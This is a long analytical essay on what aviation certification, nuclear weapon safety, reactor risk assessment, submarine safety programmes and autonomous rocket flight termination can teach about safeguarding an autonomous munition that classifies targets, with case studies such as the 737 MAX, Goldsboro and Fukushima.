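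### How the 737 MAX passed

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function much like the one in the example. Its new engines tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The FAA guidance then in force, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), stated that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. But because Boeing treated the pilots as a reliable safeguard, the failure of one sensor did not appear to breach that guidance.

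On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots reacted to an unintended MCAS activation, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause it. In the real flights, that fault also set off other warnings, which the pilots had to interpret while the nose kept dropping.

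The severity class made a large difference. A fleet that flies a million hours a year could have ten failures a year and still meet the limit for a major condition. If crews failed to recover from one in 20 of them, the fleet would lose an aircraft every two years.

Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. MCAS did what its requirements specified, and investigators did not attribute the crashes to a coding error. Neither tracing requirements to code nor measuring code coverage would therefore have exposed the problem.

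Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. Because of a 2020 reform law, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognise a warning, and consider what happens if crews act late or not at all. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew responds correctly.

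A weapon's designers could easily make Boeing's mistake. They might treat a misclassified bus as a minor problem because they assumed a supervisor would abort every wrong attack by the example munition, even though the supervisor in the earlier calculation had less than six seconds to notice the error.

### Why learned systems do not fit

DO-178C assumes that people wrote the software's logic and can explain why each part is there. This assumption fails for a neural network classifier, whose logic is learned from data. Developers can trace the program that runs the network, but no single learned number corresponds to a requirement such as "do not label a bus as armoured". Code coverage also reveals little about the network.

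*WG-114*, from EUROCAE's working group on AI, gives a different reason, describing AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other aircraft software lacks. That description seems imprecise for a trained network that no longer changes, since such a network will normally give the same answer to the same picture. The difficulty is predicting its answer to a picture it hasn't been tested on.

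Learned systems also differ from conventional software in how far their errors can be corrected. Under DO-178C, developers correct the coding mistakes they find, aiming to leave no known dangerous error. The example munition's classifier mislabels 1% of ordinary vehicles even when it meets its specification. Tracing would not remove those errors, and a function with a one-in-a-billion allowance for failure could not depend on such a classifier alone. Engineers can use it for a task where mistakes matter less, or place a more dependable safeguard, such as a run-time monitor, between its output and the harm.

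### Learning assurance and ARP6983

European regulators propose to extend development assurance to the data and the training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *learning assurance*. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and the matching checks on the way up. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For an image classifier, the work would go roughly as follows:

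1. Define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, light and types of object.
2. Specify what data those conditions require, then collect and label the data and check whether they represent the conditions.
3. Train the model and record how.
4. Test it on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs and under small disturbances.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.
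6. Test the complete system against its original requirements.

EASA (2024) published the final report of a research project that concentrated on three of the hardest parts of learning assurance: whether data are representative, whether performance carries over to new data, and whether the model and its training are robust. The project identified some methods and tools. But learning assurance depends on step 1, much as DO-178C depends on correct requirements. If nobody had listed the harvest in step 1, developers could complete every later step and still miss it.

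EASA's proposed AI rules were not binding in late 2026. EASA published the first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not answered those comments as of September 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA expects its proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety, so it does not seem to be setting a lower safety standard for machine-learning systems.

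The first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. The example munition would fall under EASA's Level 3, advanced automation, which the agency added to its guidance only in June 2026, in the latest version of a concept paper. The products developers are showing regulators tend to be more modest. One finalist in EASA's September competition helps airline crews compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

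The corresponding industry standard is also unfinished. The American body SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together, so it has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents it as the first international standard to establish industrial best practices for this purpose. The two organisations set up their joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), but in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. An analysis of reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

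Even a finished standard would mainly describe a process, and regulators would have to recognise it before manufacturers could rely on it for approval. It would not bind armed forces. The EU law behind EASA's proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Act, exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Defence ministries could adopt learning assurance voluntarily, and its data checks would suit the munition's classifier. But civil aviation has not yet used this method to approve anything as autonomous as the munition.

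### What carries over to weapons

Hazard analysis is the aviation safety method that applies best to autonomous weapons, because engineers can do it before they have any test results. Farrell and colleagues describe a civilian project that used it on a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. The engineers identified hazards such as hitting mine equipment or causing an explosion, derived safety requirements from them, and concentrated on making the drone return safely after a failure such as a lost signal.

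For the example munition, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Function | Failure condition | Likely worst effect | Class on the aviation scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate position | Error of two kilometres | Attack on a village outside the search area | Catastrophic |
| Classify vehicles | A bus scores above 0.90 | Attack on the bus | Catastrophic |
| Classify vehicles | A tank scores below 0.90 | The tank survives and may kill people later | No clear equivalent |
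| Disable the fuze after the flight | The fuze stays live | Death of a person who picks it up | Hazardous |

In the second row, one wrong score is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is a serious weakness in the munition. The reasoning behind the single-failure rule would count against this design, even though a misclassification is not quite the same as a broken part. The designers would need a second barrier that does not make the same mistakes as the classifier, which is hard to build if both rely on the same camera.

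Two of the FAA's detailed rules would also be useful. First, if a failure arises only in certain operations, its probability must meet the limit in those operations, without averaging over all flights. The munition in an earlier example failed on one harvest flight in 50 but only one flight in 245 overall, so the FAA's approach would use the figure of one in 50. Second, the FAA normally assigns a probability of 1 to conditions an aircraft is designed for, such as flying in cloud. Analysts would similarly assume that a munition approved for farmland will encounter farm machinery.

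An enemy will try to deceive a weapon, so aviation's safety method needs one major addition, a hazard analysis that includes deception from the start. The FAA's definition of an external event covers lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, and separate standards deal with security.

**Independent certification** can also be applied to weapons, as long as the certifier understands the design and can refuse approval. The 737 MAX shows how it can fail. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and lacked important information about MCAS. Secrecy makes a certifier outside government less likely for weapons, but one inside government can still be separate from the people who want the weapon. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after an official review of the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire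 over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The authority regulates the airworthiness of military aircraft. A similar body could judge evidence about targeting, though it would need staff who understand classifiers and the law of war.

**Configuration control** means knowing exactly which version of every part and program is in use, and approving each change. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA expects it at least to assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the analysis still holds, or a plan for new evidence. For the munition, the record would have to include the training data, the learned numbers and the attack threshold as well as the code. Such records can be kept in wartime, though urgency may leave little time to assess a change. Richard and colleagues suggest making someone responsible for the uncertainty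 that remains when evidence is lacking, which would at least make clear who accepted the risk.

**No-blame reporting** gives people a reason to reveal mistakes before anyone dies. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send it confidential reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Armed forces could set the same limits. An operator could then safely report entering the wrong search area and correcting it just before launch, and investigators would still examine possible war crimes.

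Reports from operators would leave out many of the munition's own near misses. If the munition almost attacked a tractor and then ran out of time, nobody would know unless it transmitted or stored a record. Someone also has to act on the reports. The encrypted identification system that performed badly in Iraq in 2003 had already done so in many exercises.

### What depends on peacetime flying

Airliners operate in conditions that change slowly and that engineers have measured for decades. According to the FAA's tables, crosswinds exceed 20 knots in about three of every 1,000 take-offs or landings, and a cargo fire occurs on about one flight in 25 million. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a munition will encounter an ambulance beside a tank. Data from past wars could provide a rough estimate, but it might be wrong for a different country or even a month later.

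Air traffic mostly cooperates. Airliners transmit their identity and altitude, follow assigned routes and answer controllers, and collision-avoidance systems depend on much of this. On a battlefield, the enemy hides or imitates someone else, and civilians carry no equipment that a munition could recognise. Friendly vehicles can still carry identification devices, and hospitals can share their coordinates, though their staff may fear that an enemy will misuse this information.

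Airlines also keep producing evidence after certification. If 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate three million flight hours annually, and their recorders and maintenance checks reveal problems that have not yet caused a crash. Armed forces would need six million flights of a half-hour munition to match that total. Each munition that attacked would also destroy much of the evidence from its flight. Reusable armed drones would provide more evidence, particularly if they recorded what their software would have attacked during training and patrols.

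Public investigation is probably the hardest practice to transfer. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation. Its sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and investigators are expected to publish a final report. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the two 737 MAX investigations, with American participation, and other airlines and regulators could use the findings.

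After a mistaken attack in war, the enemy may control the site while the attacker holds the weapon's software and data. Neither side has much reason to share evidence, and a full report would show the enemy how to deceive the weapon again. An attacker could still let an independent military body examine everything and then publish a summary, as Britain did after a Patriot missile shot down one of its Tornados. But Britain had lost its own crew to an ally's missile, so it had stronger reasons to investigate than an attacker usually has after killing foreign civilians.

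## What nuclear safety offers

Making nuclear weapons safe is closer to the problem of autonomous weapons than making airliners safe is. A nuclear weapon is built to destroy, it may go through fires and crashes that nobody has tested for, and one unintended detonation could kill more people than any air accident. Nuclear reactors are less similar because they run for decades under supervision, but reactor engineers developed ways of combining safeguards that weapons designers could also use.

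### The always/never requirement

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. Engineers call this the *always/never* problem. The two requirements conflict because any switch that can block an accidental detonation can also stick and block an authorised one. If a weapon has three interlocks, and each opens properly in 99% of authorised launches, the weapon works in only about 97% of them. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how the US Army objected to an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s because it would make them less reliable.

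At first, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the material inside the weapon. This made weapons quicker to use and let missiles carry them, but safety then depended on switches.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened. A later review by an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which Weaver quotes, found that the accident had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. Only a "low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Shorted wires or human error had left the same kind of switch enabled on other flights.

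Some safety devices of the period sensed acceleration or altitude and unlocked the bomb when the readings matched those of a real drop. But a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one released on purpose, so the sensors could measure the fall correctly without detecting whether the crew had intended it.

In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic weapons, set numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation. Until then, different offices had calculated the risk per weapon or for the whole stockpile, and per year or per lifetime, so nobody could easily compare their results. The limits became known as the *Walske criteria*:

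| Situation | Highest probability of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| An accident or other abnormal conditions | One in a million per accident or exposure |
| The weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point | One in a million |

The limit for accidents assumes that an accident has already happened, so an air force cannot meet it by arguing that its bombers rarely crash. The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which took effect in August, keeps all three figures.

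### How design replaces testing

The accident record could never have shown that weapons met these limits. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. By the formula for failure-free trials, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a nuclear detonation was below about 9% per accident. In some of the accidents, the weapons had no nuclear material inside, so the evidence is even weaker. Showing that the chance was below one in a million would have required about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation.

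Engineers at Sandia instead studied how a weapon's parts behave when they burn, melt or break. They were surprised to find that circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers filled a room with burned circuit boards to show visiting officials what could go wrong.

By 1972 Sandia had developed a new approach, *Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety*, based on three principles:

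- **Isolation.** Metal barriers surround the parts that can set off the weapon and keep stray electricity away from them.
- **Incompatibility.** The signals that open a path through the barriers are ones that an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- **Inoperability.** If an accident becomes severe enough to threaten the barriers, some part that the weapon needs in order to detonate fails first.

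A *strong link* is a switch that guards an opening in the barrier. It blocks stray power and lets power through only after it receives a particular pattern of pulses. Brewer's *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* gives an example with patterns of 12 binary pulses. A random sequence would have a 1 in 4,096 (2¹²) chance of matching one such pattern. But accidents don't produce random sequences. A loose wire might send the same pulse repeatedly, so designers choose a pattern that such faults are unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently, so an accident cannot open it through repeated tries.

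A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs for detonation and that fails early in an accident. Wolfgang compares it with the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way long before the steel around it melts. In a fuel fire, the sequence would be:

1. The fire heats the weapon, while the barriers and strong links still keep electricity out.
2. A weak link, such as a capacitor that supplies the firing current, reaches its failure temperature and stops working for good.
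3. The fire gets hotter and damages a barrier or a strong link.
4. Stray current can now get inside, but the weapon can no longer detonate.

The designers have to show that the weak link always fails before the strong link does. They do not have to predict how hot the fire will become or how long it will last. They place the two links close together because a fire that heated only the strong link could make it fail first. Engineers can test the order of failure on real parts in ovens and presses, so they do not need to list every possible accident, which would be impossible.

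Showing that a weapon meets the numerical limit still requires a calculation. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) report in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that tests and analyses gave confidence that one strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. Two independent strong links would then both fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets the limit. One link responds to a code from the operator and the other to the motion of a real flight, so the same fault is less likely to open both.

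The calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently. The second link has to hold in at least 999 of every 1,000 accidents that defeat the first. Brewer recommends looking for differences in how the safeguards work, when they operate and where they are. For instance, one interlock might be hydraulic and take ten seconds to open, while another is electric and closes again after a third of a second. Safeguards with such differences can still fail from the same cause. Slow corrosion could eat through one barrier and, years later, through a second one made of the same metal.

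Brewer accepts that nobody can test every possible accident or rigorously prove the numbers, even the figure of one in 1,000 for each set of safeguards. Sandia's managers therefore rely partly on engineering judgement, with advice from the team that designs the weapon and from an assessment team with separate funding and management. The case for the weapon's safety is an argument from physics and design, supported by tests, rather than a measured failure rate.

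### What the approach corrected and what it missed

These features would have protected a weapon much better in an accident like Goldsboro, because stray power could not have opened the strong links. The Walske criteria left out another danger, which is that a bomb's conventional explosive can go off and scatter plutonium without a nuclear detonation. This happened at Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants.

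A bomb could meet all three Walske limits and still contaminate a village in this way, since the limits apply only to nuclear detonations. In 1990 there was still no numerical standard for spreading plutonium. Designers had a partial remedy in insensitive high explosive, but only a quarter of the stockpile used it. It takes an impact of at least 1,200 miles per hour to set off, compared with about 100 for ordinary high explosive.

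That figure comes from a congressional inquiry led by the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel's full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that serious problems had gone without attention for at least a decade. The panel made three findings that bear on autonomous weapons:

- **Old weapons stayed in service.** Only 52% of the stockpile had the new detonation safety system, 13 years after its introduction. Officials had worried about one bomber-carried missile, the SRAM-A, since 1974, but removed it from bombers on alert only in June 1990, after the concerns became public.
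- **The models had been wrong.** Faster computers had recently made it possible to simulate an accidental explosion in three dimensions. The results showed that two-dimensional models had sometimes been misleading, and that the risk of a nuclear detonation was higher than previously believed for some warheads.
- **Performance had competed with safety.** The Navy had chosen ordinary explosive for its new Trident II warhead, the W88. Insensitive explosive would have meant smaller yields, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

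Defence Secretary Dick Cheney had insisted in May that the W88 "does meet all the current nuclear explosive safety standards," according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The panel nevertheless called for an urgent review of the missile. These positions are partly compatible, because a weapon can meet every existing standard and still pose a danger that no standard covers.

The panel recommended that "red teams" look for flaws in each weapon. These teams would include no one from the weapon's design team and would have direct access to senior officials. The panel also wanted anyone who claimed that a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group with no obvious reason to favor the weapons laboratories, judged that the panel's main concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the United States had retired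 older weapons.

Armed forces could adopt the red teams and the burden of proof for autonomous weapons without much change. Retiring flawed weapons would be harder in wartime. If engineers found that the example munition confused a common tractor with a tank, an army with 5,000 of the munitions in storage would be tempted to keep them until it had replacements.

### Layers and probabilities in reactors

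Engineers protect a nuclear reactor with several layers, an approach called *defence in depth*. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes and the cooling water, and in most designs a concrete building surrounds them all. Engineers also try first to prevent faults, then to detect and correct any that occur, then to cool the reactor if correction fails, then to contain the damage, and finally to protect people outside the plant.

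For the example munition, the early stages have fairly clear equivalents. A commander can choose an area without civilians, a run-time monitor can detect a wrong course, and an interlock can keep the warhead unarmed. The later stages have almost no equivalents. No containment building surrounds the explosion, and an ambulance may be unable to reach the victims.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often all the layers would fail together. Analysts start with an initiating event and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails, which gives an *event tree*. They use fault trees, as aviation engineers do, to estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. Take an invented reactor that needs electricity for cooling:

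1. The plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year.
2. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500.
3. The plant therefore loses all power 0.05 ÷ 2,500 = 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years.

The first large study of this kind was the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that had worried designers most.

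A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. This was close to the kind of accident WASH-1400 had ranked as important. The study therefore seems to have been more useful for finding weak points than for its overall figure.

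Designers could use the method on the example munition for the same purpose. Suppose its classifier mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle on one flight in 100. A separate program then blocks the attack if it detects passengers, but it misses them one time in ten. The munition would attack a bus on one flight in 1,000. But suppose half of the misclassifications occur in smoke, where the second program misses the passengers eight times in ten. Its average miss rate rises to 45%, and the munition attacks a bus on about one flight in 220. Drawing the event tree would at least prompt someone to ask how smoke affects both programs.

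The overall figure would be much less reliable than it is for a reactor, because armies lack the long operating records that power plants and airlines have. An enemy who learns that smoke makes both programs fail can also create smoke.

### Fukushima and shared causes

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan showed how a shared cause can defeat several layers of protection. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, including the low-lying rooms that held most of the generators and electrical panels. Batteries also failed at several reactors, and three reactor cores melted.

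If a flood of this kind disables the invented reactor's grid connection and both generators once in 1,000 years, the plant loses all power about 50 times as often as calculated earlier. A third generator in the same basement would barely help, because the flood would disable it too.

One generator at Fukushima kept working and provided power to cool two other reactors. Unlike most of the others, it was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building. Air cooling alone was not enough. Two more air-cooled generators survived the flood but were useless because the water had ruined the panels that distributed their power.

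In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami at the site might exceed 15 metres, but it regarded the estimate as tentative and had not strengthened the site against such a wave by 2011. Many countries require a *periodic safety review*, usually every ten years, in which the operator compares a plant with current knowledge and standards. These reviews can correct an outdated assumption only if someone is required to act on the findings.

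Ten years would be far too long for the example munition, since an enemy can change its camouflage in a week. The expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues propose for test evidence would suit it better. A review might be due after any wrong attack, any new type of decoy, or a move to a different country, and the munition would not be launched until the review was complete.

### Where physical barriers stop helping

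Several nuclear safeguards would work on an autonomous weapon because they enforce conditions that a simple device can check:

| Danger | Possible barrier | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead arms in storage | Interlocks that require a real launch, as in existing fuzes | Yes |
| Somebody launches a stolen munition | A code that the munition does not store | Yes, while the code stays secret |
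| The munition attacks outside its area | No power to the warhead unless a separate unit confirms the position | Yes, if the position is right |
| The munition lands without exploding | A small fuze battery that runs flat soon after the flight | Mostly, though the explosive remains |
| The munition mistakes a bus inside its area for a tank | None of the above | No |

The battery is a weak link in the sense used in nuclear safety, because when it runs down it disables the fuze without having to detect anything or receive a command. Some landmines already become inactive this way.

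In the last row, the barriers would not stop the attack, because an authorised operator has launched the munition, it is inside its area, and its software has issued a valid command. Nuclear design criteria have the same gap, because they cover the weapon only up to the point of authorised use. The U.S. Department of Energy's limits apply only "prior to receipt of the enabling input stimuli", that is, before the weapon gets the signals that prepare it to detonate. A nuclear bomb would still meet those limits if a crew properly armed it and dropped it on the wrong city.

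This boundary makes sense for a nuclear weapon, because the dangerous period before authorisation lasts for decades and people choose the target. The example munition is authorised at launch and selects a particular vehicle afterwards. The nuclear criteria therefore cover its years in storage but not the half hour in which it selects whom to attack.

A strong link between the classifier and the warhead would not prevent attacks on misidentified targets. The classifier would have to send a special pattern before each attack, but it would send the same pattern for a bus it mistook for a tank as for a real tank. If a person had to send the pattern instead, the link would work much better, but the munition would become semi-autonomous.

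The underlying difficulty is with incompatibility. Nuclear engineers can choose a signal that nothing in a fire or a crash resembles, but designers of a munition have no such control over what a tank looks like. Other large, hot vehicles may resemble one, and an enemy can make decoys.

A second sensor that works on different physics is a more promising safeguard. If a camera and a radar each mistook one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one vehicle in 10,000. A painted wooden decoy might fool the camera but not the radar. A combine harvester, however, is large, hot and made of steel, so it might well fool both. Such shared mistakes would make the real improvement smaller.

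Nuclear weapons also suit passive safeguards unusually well. Brewer points out that they spend nearly all their lives unpowered in storage, whereas an airliner has to keep working to stay safe. The example munition can rely on passive safeguards while it is in its crate, but once it is in flight and searching, most of its protection has to come from sensors and software that respond correctly, as in an airliner.

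The U.S. Department of Energy's order ranks safeguards. Engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, add engineered safeguards, preferably passive ones, if they can't, and rely on rules for staff only where engineering is impossible. No engineered barrier is good enough to protect a bus that the munition misidentifies, so the best option is to eliminate the hazard by using the munition where there are no buses. Scharre suggests that autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully in some such places already, for example against undersea military vehicles. An instruction to avoid towns is only a rule for staff, but the munition's boundary check can turn it into an engineered safeguard.

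### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Two properties make this likely. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. *Tight coupling* means that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

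Perrow also doubted that adding safeguards would solve the problem, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for such effects in the history of American nuclear forces and found many near misses that official accounts had left out or played down.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook what was apparently a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, which sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

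In another of Sagan's cases, a safeguard created a new danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base or its communications had merely failed. But the aircraft carried hydrogen bombs, and if it had crashed and one had detonated, commanders in the United States might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash near Thule. The bombs' conventional explosives scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear detonation.

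Normal-accident theory predicts that autonomous weapons will have accidents that nobody foresaw, and that the worst will involve many weapons acting quickly together. The example munition, used alone, is tightly coupled because nobody can intervene after launch, but it can make only one wrong attack. Two hundred of these munitions sharing target information would be more complex and more dangerous.

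Scharre, who applies Perrow's theory to these weapons, measures the danger by *damage potential*, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. A drone that fires one missile a minute could make 30 wrong attacks if it reports back every half hour, but five if it reports every five minutes. Commanders can therefore loosen the coupling by using fewer weapons at a time, limiting their ammunition and adding pauses.

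The theory also gives designers a reason to be careful with safeguards. Suppose engineers made the munition abort its attack whenever it detected a red cross. An enemy might paint red crosses on its tanks, and frustrated commanders might then switch the safeguard off, even near real ambulances.

Perrow's account of what causes accidents is more useful than his claim that they are inevitable. The claim adds little to the trial arithmetic, which already implies that a large enough force will eventually make a wrong attack. It is also hard to refute, because a long period without accidents could always be luck.

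### High-reliability organisations and SUBSAFE

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. They observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck near fuel and bombs, and many of the crew are barely out of school.

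The researchers attributed the good record to constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and letting junior staff act on what they see. For example, anyone on a carrier's deck can stop a landing. This explanation became known as *high-reliability theory*. It predicts that two forces with identical munitions could have quite different rates of mistaken attacks if only one of them drilled its operators, reported near misses and let a corporal cancel a launch.

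That prediction seems plausible, and armed forces could test it by comparing units. But most of the organisations the Berkeley group studied repeat the same work thousands of times and see the results immediately. A unit might launch a few dozen munitions in a war and never learn what some of them hit. The corporal can cancel a launch but cannot call off the attack once the munition is in flight, so good organisation can protect people only before and between flights.

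The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is probably the strongest practical evidence for the optimistic view. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed and let in seawater. Earlier ultrasonic tests of 145 joints had found about 14% below standard, and the Navy had not tested most of the rest. It set up SUBSAFE within months of the sinking.

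SUBSAFE has only two aims, to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure that a flooding submarine can return to the surface. For every part that affects these aims, the Navy requires *objective quality evidence*, such as a measurement or a test record that somebody else can check. A shipyard's assurance that it normally does good work does not count. Engineers with technical authority are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and auditors check both.

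The United States lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under the Navy's SUBSAFE safety program. Newer designs and better training must explain some of the improvement, but it is large enough that SUBSAFE probably contributed too.

The programme's narrow scope also showed in January 2005, when the certified submarine USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The crew had not used all the charts with signs of the danger. One sailor died and many were injured, but the inner hull held and the submarine surfaced. SUBSAFE did not prevent the collision because it did not cover navigation.

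A similar programme could certify that the example munition's warhead stays unarmed outside the search area, with a test record for every fuze, position unit and boundary check. Those parts do the same thing each time, and engineers can inspect them one by one. A classifier has no part that an auditor can measure like a pipe joint, so the certificate could not cover which vehicles the munition attacks inside the area.

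## What space launch safety offers

A rocket that veers off course can reach a town within minutes, so American launch ranges fit rockets with a means of destroying them in flight. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the destruct command by radio. On many rockets, an onboard computer now makes this decision without human approval. Marzolf (2025), a systems engineer and retired US Air Force colonel, describes these *autonomous flight termination systems* as standard equipment in space launches.

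Autonomous flight safety systems are a useful precedent for the example munition because safety authorities already trust a computer to set off explosives by itself after launch. But the computer's task is much simpler than the munition's. It uses position and velocity rather than pictures, and its purpose is to keep the rocket away from people.

### How a rocket decides to destroy itself

The main American standard is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319, which the major US test ranges share. A system that follows it works roughly like this:

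1. At least two independent sources report the rocket's position and velocity. One is typically a satellite navigation receiver and another an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.
2. The computer checks whether the reports are valid.
3. It calculates where the rocket would come down if the engines stopped now.
4. It compares this landing point, and other values such as speed, with rules that engineers loaded before the flight.
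5. If the rocket breaks a rule, the computer fires the destruct system, which ends the thrust and usually bursts the fuel tanks. Nothing can reverse the command.

The rocket carries two complete sets of self-destruct equipment, which have separate batteries and are mounted as far apart as possible. Either set must be able to destroy the rocket alone, so that no single failure can prevent its destruction. Two computers that run the same program could still fail together, so the standard requires that no credible software fault can defeat both. It also suggests a separate circuit that destroys the rocket if the processors stop working.

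The Range Commanders Council is less strict about destroying a healthy rocket by mistake. If a single failure could cause this without endangering anyone, the rocket's owner can formally accept the risk of losing the mission.

The standard also guards against the system being off when it is needed. Normally, crews have to arm it before they can arm the circuits that ignite the engines. During flight, it may switch itself off only after at least two different conditions, such as elapsed time and altitude, confirm that the rocket stage has reached orbit or can no longer reach a populated area.

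### How engineers write and test the rules

Engineers write new rules for each mission because the route, the rocket and the places to protect differ. The simplest rule is a line on the map that the predicted landing point must not cross. Suppose debris can scatter up to 10 kilometres from that point, and the point is moving towards a town at 2 kilometres per second. If the system takes a quarter of a second to act, a delay most ranges accept, the line has to be at least 10.5 kilometres from the town. If a safety officer and a radio link took three seconds, the line would have to be 16 kilometres away. A faster system therefore lets a rocket fly routes that would otherwise be too close to people.

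Another rule applies before the rocket's path crosses, for example, an inhabited island. The computer checks whether the rocket is still working well enough to complete its mission and, if it isn't, destroys it over the sea. A further rule limits how long the rocket may keep flying without valid tracking data. The Range Commanders Council allows gaps of up to three seconds.

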